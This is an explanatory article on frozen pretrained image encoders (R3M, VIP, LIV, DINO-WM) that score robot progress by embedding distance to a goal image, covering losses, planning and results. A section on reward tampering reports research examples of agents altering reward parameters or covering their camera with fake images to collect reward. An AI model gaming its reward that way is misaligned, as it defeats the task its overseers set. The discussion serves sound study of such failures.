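# Frozen pretrained visual encoders as goal spaces for robot rewards

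## What is a frozen goal space, and what does freezing the encoder prevent?

A frozen goal space is a way of scoring a robot's progress by comparing images. A neural network converts an image of the finished task, such as a kitchen with the microwave door open, and the robot's current camera view into two lists of numbers. The closer the lists are, the higher the score. "Frozen" means that the network does not change while the robot learns, so the same two images get the same score throughout training.

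The method addresses the difficulty of computing rewards for real robots in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The system learns a policy, which is a function that maps observations (camera images, joint angles) to actions (motor commands). In a simulator, a programmer can compute the reward from the exact position of every object. In a real kitchen, those positions aren't directly available, so engineers have to install sensors or write code for each task to compute a reward. Specifying the goal with an image requires only one photograph.

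Comparing the photographs pixel by pixel would work badly, since a shadow across the counter can change more pixels than a door swinging open. A network called an encoder therefore first turns each image into a list of numbers, called its embedding. If the list has two numbers, each image is a point on a sheet of paper. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the goal is still a point, and success still means getting close to it.

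Four systems matter most here. *R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) trained an encoder on videos of people doing everyday activities and used its embeddings as the visual input to robot policies. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduced VIP, an encoder meant to provide both the visual input and, through distances between its embeddings, the reward. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended VIP so that the goal could also be a sentence. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) took DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and trained a world model on top of it, a network that predicts the next embedding from past embeddings and actions. DINO-WM chooses actions with a planner rather than a policy. The planner tries many action sequences and keeps those whose predicted outcomes are nearest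 the goal.

### The distance reward

The reward in the VIP paper fits on one line. Let S be the closeness of an image to the goal, which Ma and colleagues define as the negative Euclidean distance between the two embeddings (ordinary straight-line distance, with a minus sign so that nearer means higher). Each step the robot takes then earns

R = S(next image, goal) − S(current image, goal)

A step that reduces the distance from 10 to 7 earns a reward of −7 − (−10) = 3. A step that increases it from 7 to 8 earns a reward of −1. A robot that stands still earns zero reward, however close it is to the goal.

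*Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) uses an older method, in which the reward at each step is the negative distance between the current embedding and the goal embedding. A robot that stays at a distance of 2 therefore receives a reward of −2 at every step.

The two recipes are more alike than they look. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future: a reward k steps away counts only γ^k as much, where γ is a number a little below 1. With that γ, the VIP reward splits into two parts:

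R = (1 − γ) · S(next, goal) + [γ · S(next, goal) − S(current, goal)]

The part before the bracket is the raw distance reward, scaled down. The bracket is a shaping term that rewards progress. With γ = 0.9, the step from 10 to 7 earns −0.7 for the remaining distance and +3.7 for the progress, which again totals 3. When the discounted brackets are added up over a long episode, the intermediate distances cancel and leave only the starting distance, which no action can change. The shaping term therefore doesn't change which policy is best, but Ma and colleagues argue that it makes learning faster and more robust.

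Without discounting, the whole reward cancels in this way. Write S₀ for the closeness of the first image and S_T for that of the last:

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (S_T − S_{T−1}) = S_T − S₀

Distances to the goal of 10, 7, 8 and 2 give rewards of 3, −1 and 6, a total of 8. A detour through 10, 14 and 2 also totals 8. Because the total depends only on the first and last images, a robot cannot accumulate reward by moving back and forth. The drawback is that the total is meaningful only if the last embedding is near the goal for the right reason. LIV uses the same formula, which it calls a potential-based reward, but measures closeness by a scaled cosine similarity (based on the angle between two embeddings) instead of straight-line distance.

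### How training can shrink the distance without moving the robot

All of this assumes that the encoder stays fixed during training. For example, a simple encoder might multiply the robot's position x by a single number w. If the robot is at 0, the goal is at 10 and w is 1, the distance between their embeddings is 10. If training can adjust both w and the robot's behaviour to reduce that distance, it can shrink w to 0.01, which brings the distance down to 0.1 without moving the robot. With w fixed at 1, the robot has to drive to 9.9 to bring the distance down to 0.1.

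(The VIP reward, being a difference, is open to the opposite trick. If both of its terms use the same w, a one-unit step towards the goal earns w, so training that could touch w would blow it up: at w = 100 the same step pays a hundred times as much. Freezing rules that out too.)

The shrinking case is called representation collapse. *iQRL* (2024) defines complete collapse as the encoder mapping every observation to the same constant. Every image then has the same embedding as the goal.

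World-model training is a well-documented source of pressure in that direction. A world model learns by reducing the gap between its predicted embedding and the embedding of the image that followed. *CF-JEPA* (2026) explains that if the encoder can also change, training has a trivial solution in which every image maps to the same vector and the loss is zero. In the one-number example, a prediction that misses by one unit of position has a loss of w squared. Shrinking w from 1 to 0.01 reduces that loss by a factor of 10,000 without improving the prediction.

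This has happened in experiments with encoders that were not frozen. In *DeepMDP* (2019), minimising the error in predicting the next embedding drove the embeddings of all states to zero. *JEPA for RL* (2025) reports the same kind of failure in Cart Pole, where the task is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. When the encoder learned from the prediction loss alone, it mapped all inputs to one embedding.

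Policy training does not always corrupt an encoder it can reach. In the Cart Pole work, the collapse went away when the experimenters let the policy's learning signal flow back into the encoder. The reward came from outside the encoder, one point for every frame with the pole upright, so an encoder that discarded the pole's angle would have reduced the policy's reward. The danger arises only when the encoder also produces the reward.

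Collapse is avoidable even when the image features keep changing as the policy learns. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) describes DISCERN, a system whose reward is similarity in an embedding built on the policy's own image features. To keep the embedding informative, they trained it to pick the true goal out of a set of decoy images, given only the state the agent had reached. A constant embedding could do no better than chance at this task. Their agents learned to reach goals in Atari games, simulated control tasks and the 3D environments of DeepMind Lab. However, a changing goal space makes scores from different points in training hard to compare. The same pair of images could score 0.6 one day and 0.8 the next, so the score alone would not show whether the agent had improved or the embedding had changed.

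### What freezing closes off, and what it leaves open

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. In its main example, an agent in a grid world should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, some tiles set the parameters of the reward function. An agent that maximises its reward will step on those tiles until rocks earn as much reward as diamonds, then collect both. In another version, the agent can't change the parameters, but it can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped over a camera lens. It then gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

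In a goal space, the encoder's parameters are part of the reward function, and the camera image is its input. Freezing the encoder stops training from changing the reward through those parameters, so no update can shrink w any more. The parallel with Everitt and colleagues is loose, because they consider an agent that alters its reward by acting in the world, whereas in collapse the training procedure alters it. Freezing also only means that the training code does not modify the encoder file. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, though that worry is remote for an arm learning to open drawers.

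Interference with the camera's view is a more immediate worry. A photograph of the finished task held up to the lens changes the embedding without changing the kitchen, as does an arm that happens to hide the object it should have moved. Everitt and colleagues describe a partial deterrent. When an agent acts on the same observations that determine its reward, corrupting them also deprives it of information it needs. This applies to VIP policies because one encoder supplies both their input and their reward.

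A reward can also go wrong without tampering. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which the reward function assigns high reward to states nobody wanted, and their remedies for tampering don't solve it. In a goal space, the problem arises wherever the encoder gives two different situations nearly the same embedding. Suppose an encoder records how far along the table the gripper is but not how high. If the goal is 10 along and 5 up, the embedding of a gripper lying on the table at 10 is at distance zero from the goal's embedding. Freezing the encoder preserves that mistake for as long as the encoder is used.

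*From Observations to States* (2026), a paper about time series forecasting, gives a formal argument for freezing the encoder. A predictor trained against a frozen encoder cannot succeed by always giving the same output, because the targets cannot change to match it. But the proof assumes that the encoder maps different observations to different representations. That is reasonable for the paper's encoder, which comes from an autoencoder and so has to retain enough information for a decoder to rebuild the input. R3M and VIP were not trained to reconstruct their input, so for them the assumption has to be checked for each task.

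An encoder can keep observations apart and still represent the task poorly. In *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel, whose encoder learns together with the world model, under an extra loss term that forces the embeddings to spread out. On a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube, planning succeeded in 74% of trials. They then put a random photograph behind the scene in each episode, left the arm, cube and dynamics unchanged, and retrained the model. Success fell to 52%. The embeddings still spread out, but mostly by background, while different positions of the arm and cube were squeezed into tight clusters, a failure the paper calls static collapse. A frozen encoder cannot develop this fault during robot training, but it may already have a similar one from pretraining. As *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026)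 notes, a representation that has not collapsed can still miss differences that matter for the task, or react to ones that do not.

Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, raises a different objection, that straight-line distance is the same in both directions. The distance from an intact cup to a broken one equals the distance back, although a broken cup cannot become intact again. Hu tested whether learned distances could identify irreversible steps in four simulated environments. LeWorldModel, again with an unfrozen encoder, scored between 0.39 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A distance that Hu designed to depend on direction scored 0.95 or more. The symmetry comes from the distance formula, and VIP's distance is also symmetric.

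A drawback of freezing is that if the encoder omits something the task needs, robot training cannot restore it. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) raises this concern about a world model built on frozen DINOv2 features. In the model's predictions, the scene barely moved and the robot arm disappeared for most of the sequence. The cause turned out to be a training signal that covered each demonstration too sparsely, and the fix left the encoder frozen. Failures in a frozen goal space are therefore not necessarily caused by freezing, and a frozen encoder does not necessarily protect the networks built on top of it.

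### Why the developers froze their encoders

The developers wanted to reuse one encoder everywhere because robot data is expensive, and they hardly mentioned collapse as a reason for freezing it. Nair and colleagues built R3M as a "frozen perception module" that others could download and apply to any manipulation task. With it, a real arm learned tasks such as folding a towel from 20 demonstrations. They did not propose it as a reward. In the VIP paper, Ma and colleagues also used about 20 demonstrations per real-robot task. When they trained a second VIP encoder on those demonstrations alone and froze it, the resulting policies failed at all four tasks. The original encoder was also frozen, so its advantage came from training on a large collection of human video.

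Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument for DINO-WM. They say that perception is a general skill that benefits from internet-scale data, and that learning it from scratch in each new environment is inefficient and often impossible. Collapse is a threat to a system like theirs because it trains a predictor against the encoder's own output, but the papers that stress this risk came later. Chen and colleagues describe freezing as one of the early ways to prevent collapse. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) does too, but criticizes freezing for making the representation less flexible.

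An encoder called "frozen" may be frozen for only some stages of its use. In the LIV paper, for example, Ma and colleagues sometimes adjust their encoder on robot data, then freeze it and train the policy. Distances measured before and after the adjustment belong to two different goal spaces.

The VIP paper treats the frozen encoder as part of the Markov decision process, the formal description of a task's states, actions, their effects and the reward. The encoder is used to compute both the states the policy receives and the reward, so swapping it gives the robot a different task, even with the same kitchen and the same goal photograph. If the encoder drops some detail, the reward cannot penalise the robot for getting it wrong, and a policy that relies on the embedding alone cannot perceive it. Nothing the robot does in training can correct this, because the videos and objective used to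 train the encoder have already determined which situations have similar embeddings.

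## How do R3M, VIP and LIV learn distances from video?

R3M, VIP and LIV all learn from first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. The video contains no rewards, motor commands or robots, but its frames are in order. If someone opens a microwave over 100 frames, frame 90 is usually closer to the finished task than frame 10, so an encoder can learn about progress without frame labels. R3M is trained on the order itself. VIP is trained so that the distance to the last frame reflects how many frames remain. LIV adds a sentence as a second way to specify the goal.

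This pretraining updates the encoders' weights, which users then freeze. In the formulas below, d(a, b) is the straight-line distance between the embeddings of images a and b.

### R3M: the order of frames and a written description

Nair and colleagues trained R3M on Ego4D, which pairs more than 3,500 hours of video from over 70 locations around the world with a short written description of each clip. The encoder is a ResNet, a common type of image network. They released it in three sizes and ran their experiments with the 50-layer version, ResNet50.

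The first part of the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) comes from time-contrastive learning. The training code draws three frames from a clip, i, j and k, in that order, plus a frame x from another clip. It then computes

L_time = −log [ e^(−d(i, j)) / ( e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, k)) + e^(−d(i, x)) ) ]

where e is about 2.718. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when frame i is much closer to j than to k or x. If the three distances are 2, 3 and 5, the loss is 0.35. Bringing j in to a distance of 1 cuts it to 0.14. The decoy task that kept DISCERN's goal space informative works on a similar principle, with j here as the right answer and k and x as the decoys.

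This loss depends only on the differences between the three distances. Adding 10 to each distance multiplies every term in the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. The loss therefore favours a clear ordering but sets no particular distance for one frame of progress.

The formula also measures distances from the earliest frame, whereas a distance reward measures them from the goal, which is the last frame. Suppose three successive frames lie at positions 0, −1 and 2 on a line. From the first frame, the second is at distance 1 and the third at distance 2, which is the order that lowers the loss. But the distances to the third frame are 2, then 3, then 0, so a robot following this path would lose reward before gaining any. Adding the reverse comparison, with the last frame as the reference, would remove this problem but would still determine only the order of the distances.

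The second part of the loss brings in the written descriptions. A second network, G, takes the embeddings of a clip's first frame and a later frame, along with a description l, and returns a score for how well the change between the two frames completes the description. Its loss has the same shape:

L_language = −log [ e^G(0, j, l) / ( e^G(0, j, l) + e^G(0, i, l) + e^G(0′, j′, l) ) ]

Here 0 is the first frame, i comes before j, and 0′ and j′ are frames from a clip that the description does not fit. The score should rise as the clip goes on and be higher for the right clip than for a wrong one. Nair and colleagues reasoned that an encoder has to represent the plate and the apple for another network to recognise "putting the apple on the plate" from its output.

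G may make little use of the sentence it is given. In the LIV paper, Ma and colleagues used the pretrained R3M score, with no further training, to plan robot actions in a simulated kitchen. Planning succeeded in 8.8% of trials with the right instruction and 12.1% with random ones. They attribute this to the network having learned to give high scores to any large visible change, because frames further apart in time usually look more different. This tested G, not distance in R3M's embedding space, but the same encoder supplied G's inputs.

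The last part of the loss keeps the embeddings small. With z for the embedding of a frame, the full loss is

L = λ₁·L_time + λ₂·L_language + λ₃·‖z‖₁ + λ₄·‖z‖₂

where the λs are fixed weights. ‖z‖₁, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in z, and ‖z‖₂ is the length of z as a vector. For the embedding (3, 0, −4) they are 7 and 5. The L1 penalty pushes many of the numbers towards zero. Nair and colleagues wanted this because of a familiar weakness of imitation learning: a policy trained on a few demonstrations drifts into situations they do not cover. They expected a more compact input to reduce the damage, and in their tests removing any of the three ingredients (time, language or the penalty) hurt performance.

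Those tests kept the encoder frozen. A small network took the embedding and the robot's joint readings as input and learned to copy the actions in demonstrations. On 12 simulated tasks, this beat learning the visual features from scratch by more than 20%. The tests did not use distance to a goal image.

### VIP: reinforcement learning on human video

In the VIP paper, Ma and colleagues wanted the distances themselves to work as rewards. They treated the whole collection of human video as one offline, goal-conditioned reinforcement learning problem. Offline means that the learner has only recordings and cannot try anything out, and goal-conditioned means that the reward depends on a goal image g. Any later frame of a clip can serve as the goal for the frames before it. The reward r is 0 at the goal and −1 at every other frame, so the best behaviour is to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

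The direct version of the problem is to find the policy that maximises

expected discounted reward − KL(situations and actions the policy produces ‖ those in the recordings)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It penalises the policy for departing from what people did in the videos. This problem cannot be solved from the videos because they are not labelled with actions. Even if it could be, a policy for human hands would be of little use to a robot.

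Ma and colleagues solve a companion problem instead, called the dual. The original problem amounts to choosing how often to visit each situation, subject to a bookkeeping rule that visits to a situation must match the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Fenchel duality, a standard tool of convex optimisation, replaces the choice of visits with a choice of prices for breaking the rule, one price per situation. These prices form a value function V(o; g), which estimates the discounted reward still to come when the current image is o and the goal is g. For a given encoder, the best V is the one that minimises

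(1 − γ)·V(first; g) + log mean exp( r + γ·V(next; g) − V(current; g) )

"First" is the first frame of the clip, "current" and "next" are consecutive frames, the mean is over many such pairs, exp(x) is e to the power x, and γ is the discount from the previous section. The expression doesn't include actions because an action affects it only by determining the next frame, which is already in the recording.

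That step requires a deterministic world, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The proof also requires an encoder that never gives two different images the same embedding. Ma and colleagues point out that appending the image to its own embedding would guarantee this. VIP doesn't do so, and it reduces an input of 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) to an embedding of 1,024. The derivation therefore assumes a property that a goal space can lack.

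Finally, Ma and colleagues do without a separate network for V. They set V(o; g) = −d(o, g), so an image's value is its closeness to the goal. This also assumes that distances in a 1,024-dimensional space can reproduce the best value function for every pair of frames in 72,000 clips, which is not guaranteed.

### The distances VIP is meant to learn

With a reward of −1 per step, the best value function counts the steps that remain and discounts the later ones. An image k steps from the goal should be at distance

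d_k = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(k−1) = (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

VIP uses γ = 0.98, so the ideal distance is 1 at one step from the goal, 1 + 0.98 = 1.98 at two steps, about 9.1 at ten and about 31.8 at fifty. However long the clip, the distance never exceeds 1 / 0.02 = 50. The paper's appendix adds one more term to this sum, which would make the distance 1.98 at one step from the goal.

Each distance follows from the one before it by a simple rule:

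d(current, g) = 1 + γ·d(next, g)

If the next frame is at a distance of 8.31 from the goal, the current frame should be at 1 + 0.98 × 8.31, or about 9.15. The distance therefore falls at every step along a perfect path to the goal. Ma and colleagues prove this under the same assumptions.

However, the steps do not all receive the same reward. VIP rewards each step by how much it reduces the distance to the goal. With ideal distances, the final step receives a reward of 1, the step taken from fifty steps away receives 0.37, and the one from a hundred steps away receives 0.14. Discounting makes the rewards smaller far from the goal, so a small error in the embedding can cancel them out more easily there.

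### The VIP loss, and a sign to watch

Training pushes the encoder towards these distances by minimising

L_VIP = (1 − γ)·d(first, g) + log mean exp( 1 + γ·d(next, g) − d(current, g) )

The signs in VIP's loss differ between published statements of it, so they are worth checking before implementing VIP from the printed equations. The loss in the main text of the VIP paper has d(current, g) + 1 − γ·d(next, g) inside the exponential, which reverses the sign of the reward in the dual problem above but leaves the other two signs unchanged. Ma and colleagues kept these signs in the version published at ICLR in 2023. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix and their restatement of VIP in the LIV paper reverse all three signs of the dual problem, and the formula above follows those two sources.

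The derivation supports that choice. Rewriting the encoder's maximisation as a minimisation puts a minus sign in front of the logarithm. Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a curved function to the function of an average, then lets the minus sign move inside the exponential, where it applies to the whole expression. Minimising the loss as printed in the main text would favour a small distance to the goal for the current frame and a large one for the next, so images would move away from the goal as the task neared completion.

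The first term of the loss pulls together the first and last frames of a clip, which are the furthest apart in time, whereas R3M's time-contrastive loss attracts frames that are close in time. The second term keeps them apart. If the encoder puts the current frame and the next frame both at distance 8.31 from the goal, the exponent is 0.83 and the pair contributes e^0.83, or about 2.3, to the mean. If it puts the current frame at the ideal distance of 9.15, the exponent is 0 and the contribution is 1. Applied to every pair of neighbouring frames, this term spreads the clip out, with the start furthest from the goal. Ma and colleagues call the method implicit time-contrastive learning because no term directly pushes the middle frames away from the goal.

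The second term penalizes distances that are too short but barely penalizes those that are too long. A current frame at distance 12, which is too far away, contributes just 0.06. Only the first term, which pulls the first frame toward the goal, limits this overshooting, and its weight is just 0.02. If every distance in the loss grew by 10, the first term would rise by 0.2 and the second would fall by 0.2, except for pairs whose next frame is the goal itself, since that distance stays at 0. The loss therefore hardly fixes the overall scale, so 9.1 and 31.8 are theoretical targets, not distances to expect from the trained encoder.

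Ma and colleagues tested the importance of the first term, which pulls the first and last frames together, by training another encoder on the step rule alone, with a squared error in place of the exponential. As a frozen reward for planning in a simulated kitchen, this encoder beat the older encoders when the gripper started near the object, but did far worse than VIP when the gripper started further away. The researchers attribute VIP's advantage at longer distances to the first term, but the change in the form of the error may account for some of the difference.

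VIP was trained on the Ego4D clips that Nair and colleagues had prepared for R3M. There are about 72,000 clips, each 10 to 150 frames long, with 4.3 million frames in total. VIP uses the same ResNet50 architecture and training settings as R3M but ignores the written descriptions. For each clip, the training code adds three pairs of frames from other clips to the second term, which pushes unrelated scenes away from the goal.

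This shared setup makes it easier to see what the objective contributes. Ma and colleagues ran both frozen encoders on recordings of successful real-robot demonstrations and counted how often the distance to the last frame increased from one frame to the next. It increased at 24% of steps with VIP and 32% with R3M. As visual input for imitation learning, the two performed almost equally well, with average success rates of 53.6% for VIP and 55.9% for R3M. So the VIP objective mainly changed the distances between embeddings, and had much less effect on how useful they are as a description of the scene. Even with VIP, a robot that exactly repeated a successful demonstration would lose reward on about one step in four.

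### LIV: a sentence as the goal

VIP needs a picture of the finished task, which someone has to produce before the robot has done it. Ma and colleagues designed LIV so that a sentence could also specify the goal. LIV has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce embeddings in the same space. The sentence "open the fridge" becomes a point in that space, as a photograph of an open fridge does, so we can measure its distance from the robot's camera image.

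LIV's scaled cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings (1 when they point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions) divided by 1 − γ:

S(a, b) = cosine(a, b) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.98, the closeness S ranges from −50 to 50. Written in terms of closeness, the VIP rule is S(current, g) = γ·S(next, g) − 1. The goal image has a closeness of 50 to itself, so an image one step earlier should have a closeness of 0.98 × 50 − 1 = 48, which is a cosine of 48/50 = 0.96. The same rule gives an ideal cosine of about 0.63 ten steps from the goal and −0.27 fifty steps away.

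Ma and colleagues write down the obvious language version of the VIP loss, which replaces the goal image g with a sentence l. But if one copy of the loss trains distances to images and another trains distances to sentences, the photograph of the open fridge and the words "open the fridge" could end up far apart.

Their answer runs through CLIP, OpenAI's widely used image-and-text model, which learned by matching pictures with their captions. Take a "video" that consists of its last frame g repeated. The first, current and next frames are now all g, and the exponent in the language loss shrinks to 1 + (1 − γ)·S(g, l). Taking the 1 out of the logarithm leaves

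−log [ e^((1 − γ)·S(g, l)) / mean of e^((1 − γ)·S(g′, l)) ] + 1

where g′ stands for the last frames of all the videos. Apart from the added 1, this is the contrast used to train CLIP: given a sentence, the matching picture should score higher than the others. Since (1 − γ)·S is just the cosine, even the scaling agrees. CLIP's training is, in this sense, the VIP objective applied to videos in which nothing moves.

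The VIP loss for a sentence averages over frames from videos that the sentence describes. In the static case, if only one video fits the sentence, the average contains only g, and the fraction is always 1. The proof introduces a comparison with wrong pictures by replacing this average with one over the last frames of the whole dataset. This is sensible in training, where each batch mixes many clips, but the comparison comes from the choice of sample and does not follow from the idea of counting steps.

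The final LIV loss simply adds the two pieces:

L_LIV = (VIP loss with the last frame as goal) + (CLIP-style contrast between last frames and sentences)

The first part arranges the frames of a clip by their distance to the last frame. The second ties the last frame to its description, so that frames near the last frame should also be near the description. For pretraining, Ma and colleagues also kept the direct language version of the VIP loss, because it gave better models in early trials.

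LIV starts from CLIP's published parameters, with its ResNet50 for images and its transformer for text, and continues training on EPIC-KITCHENS. This dataset of first-person kitchen videos has 90,000 annotated segments, 20 million frames and about 20,000 different descriptions. LIV therefore learned to match words with images partly from CLIP's captioned pictures and partly from the kitchen videos, while it learned to measure progress from the videos.

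Ma and colleagues then ran the pretrained LIV encoder, unchanged, on videos of robots. In some videos, the robot performed an action and then reversed it, such as opening a fridge and then closing it. The goal image was the last frame, with the fridge closed, and the goal sentence described the opening. The distances to the two goals moved in opposite directions, as they should. With CLIP, the distances to a sentence were much noisier on robot videos. However, LIV failed on other videos, and its distance to a sentence generally fell less smoothly than its distance to an image. These are selected examples, so they show that image and sentence goals can give consistent distances on robot videos, but not how often they do.

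### What each objective makes near and far

| | R3M | VIP | LIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings together | Frames close in time | First and last frames of a clip | First and last frames of a clip; last frame and its description |
| Spreads apart | Frames further apart in time; frames from other clips | Neighbouring frames, by about one discounted step; frames from other clips | Neighbouring frames, by about one discounted step; last frames and descriptions that do not match |
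| Use of text | Shapes the image encoder during training | None | Can serve as the goal |
| Training video | Ego4D | The same Ego4D clips | EPIC-KITCHENS, starting from CLIP |

All three objectives use time as a stand-in for progress, which works best when the people in the videos move steadily toward a goal. If someone wanders off halfway through a clip and comes back, the detour still counts as progress. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in the VIP paper that a random 50-frame piece of Ego4D may not show a task from start to finish. They also list the symmetry of the distance as a limitation, but report that it did not noticeably affect VIP's results.

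Another limitation of the formulas is that an encoder can order and space video frames correctly without recording which object moved. Suppose a red mug and a blue mug stand side by side, and a person slides the red one 10 cm to the right in some clips and the blue one in others. An encoder could record only the sum of the two mugs' positions, each measured in centimetres from where that mug started. In every clip this sum moves steadily towards its final value, so the encoder can put the frames in the right order and, after some stretching of the scale, space them as VIP requires. If a robot is given a goal image in which the red mug has moved, the sum for that image is 10. Sliding the blue mug instead also gives a sum of 10, so the distance to the goal is zero even though the robot moved the wrong mug.

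The comparisons with other clips penalize such an encoder only weakly. VIP would have to draw a blue-mug clip as one of the three extra clips for a red-mug clip, out of some 72,000. Most of the other clips show a different room, which the encoder can recognize by the wallpaper. Language helps more, because a description may name the red mug. Even then, R3M and LIV reward separating the mugs only when the wrong answer in the comparison is a similar scene with the other mug moving, and neither method deliberately samples such pairs. An encoder may still learn to tell the mugs apart as a by-product of learning other distinctions, but none of the three losses requires it.

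## How does a robot plan toward a goal image in frozen DINO features?

R3M, VIP and LIV learn from the order of video frames. DINOv2, the encoder in DINO-WM, learns from still photographs, so nothing in its training ties feature distance to the number of steps left in a task. Zhou and colleagues compensate by planning with a world model. The planner compares predicted end points with the goal, so the distance doesn't have to fall steadily during the task.

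### Patch features

Meta trained DINOv2 without captions or labels on LVD-142M, a collection of about 142 million images. The training method, self-distillation, uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. Each copy receives a different crop of the same photograph, and training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output. A crop of a mug's handle and a crop of the whole mug should then produce similar outputs, which pushes the network to represent the mug and ignore the framing. The teacher changes slowly because its parameters are a running average of the student's past parameters. Training also hides some squares of the student's image, and the student has to match the teacher's output for those squares.

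This training can also collapse, because the two copies would agree perfectly if they gave the same output for every image. DINOv2's training includes extra steps that prevent this by keeping the outputs varied.

DINOv2 divides an image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels and computes an embedding, called a patch feature, for each square. DINO-WM shrinks each camera image to 196 × 196 pixels, which makes 14 rows of 14 squares. Each patch feature has 384 numbers, so one image becomes 75,264 numbers. DINOv2 also computes an embedding of the whole image, called the CLS embedding, which has only 384 numbers.

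Patch features preserve location, so sliding a block across a table changes the features of the patches it leaves and the patches it enters. A global embedding represents the same change with 384 numbers that also describe everything else in the image.

### Predicting the next features

The world model is a transformer with about 19 million parameters. A transformer is a network in which each part of the input can draw on the others. In Push-T, a simulated task in which a pusher slides a T-shaped block to a target position, the model receives the patch features of the last three frames and the accompanying actions. A small network turns each action into ten numbers, which are attached to the features of every patch. The transformer then predicts the features of all 196 patches in the next frame at once.

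With z_t for the patch features of frame t, and P for the predictor, training minimises

L = ‖ P(z_{t−2}, z_{t−1}, z_t; actions) − z_{t+1} ‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences over all 75,264 numbers. The target z_{t+1} comes from the frozen encoder, which rules out collapse at this stage.

Zhou and colleagues also had to block other shortcuts. Neighbouring frames look so alike that a predictor could do well by forecasting no change, so in most environments the "next" frame is five simulator steps later. The predictor also processes several consecutive frames together during training, so it can copy the answer from later frames unless a mask hides them. On Push-T, increasing the history from one frame to three lowered the success rate from 0.76 to 0.08 without the mask, but raised it from 0.76 to 0.92 with the mask.

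The developers trained a separate decoder to turn predicted features back into images for people to look at. Planning doesn't use this decoder. When they also trained the predictor on the decoder's loss, the success rate on Push-T fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

### One planning cycle

To plan, DINO-WM encodes the current image and the goal image. It then looks for the action sequence that minimises

C = ‖ ẑ_T − z_g ‖²

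where z_g is the goal's embedding and ẑ_T is the predicted embedding after the last action, T steps ahead. The hat marks a prediction. The cost ignores everything before the last step, so a sequence can move away from the goal to get through a door, as long as the door and the way back both fit within those T steps.

The robot searches for action sequences with the cross-entropy method (CEM). In a simple example, the embedding is a block's position on a line, which starts at 0, and the goal is 10. Each sequence has two pushes, and the world model correctly predicts that the block moves by their sum.

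1. CEM draws random sequences from a bell curve. Pushes of 4 and 3 end at 7, with a squared distance of 9. Pushes of 5 and 1 end at 6 and cost 16. Pushes of 2 and 2 end at 4 and cost 36, and pushes of −3 and 1 end at −2 and cost 144.
2. It keeps the cheapest sequences, known as the elites. If it keeps two, their average is a first push of 4.5 and a second of 2, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.
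3. It draws new sequences from a bell curve with that average and spread. One of them might be 5 and 3.5, which ends at 8.5 and costs 2.25.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the robot carries out the first action or first few actions of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and starts again from step 1.

A close relative, MPPI, weights the sampled sequences by cost when it computes the average.

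A real search is larger. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) used a DINO-WM model in Robocasa, a kitchen simulator. Each plan took 15 rounds of 300 sequences, or 4,500 in total. Each sequence was three model steps long, and the search kept the 10 best per round. In Zhou and colleagues' timing test, 10 rounds of 100 sequences took 53 seconds on one graphics card.

The final plan is usually the average of the elites. Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* that CEM never scores this average. In the example above, the average of the two elites ends at 6.5, which is worse than the better elite. If two elites pass an obstacle on opposite sides, their average could be a path straight into it.

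Taking a new picture and replanning corrects some of these mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues executed a whole plan without taking new pictures, the success rate was 0.80 in a maze and 0.74 in a two-room environment with a door. With replanning, these rates rose to 0.98 and 0.96. On Push-T, the rate rose only from 0.86 to 0.90.

### Results in six simulated environments

Zhou and colleagues trained a world model for each of six environments. In Maze, a ball with inertia has to roll to a target. In Wall, the agent has to pass through a door into another room. In Reach, a two-joint arm has to match a whole pose, and in Push-T, both the block and the pusher have to end in the right place. In the last two environments, a simulated robot arm rearranges a rope in one and gathers about a hundred particles into a square in the other.

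They then replaced the encoder and trained a new predictor for each replacement. Every encoder in the table stayed frozen. The first four columns give success rates on 50 start-goal pairs. The last two give the Chamfer distance on 10 pairs. This distance measures how far the points of one shape lie from the nearest points of the other, so lower is better.

| Frozen encoder | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T | Rope | Granular |
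|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, patch features | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| DINOv2, global embedding | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| R3M | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.08 | 0.90 |

On Push-T, 45 successes out of 50 goals are consistent with a true success rate of about 79% to 96%. Patch features beat the other encoders on that task by far too much for chance to explain, but R3M and the global DINOv2 embedding differ by only one goal.

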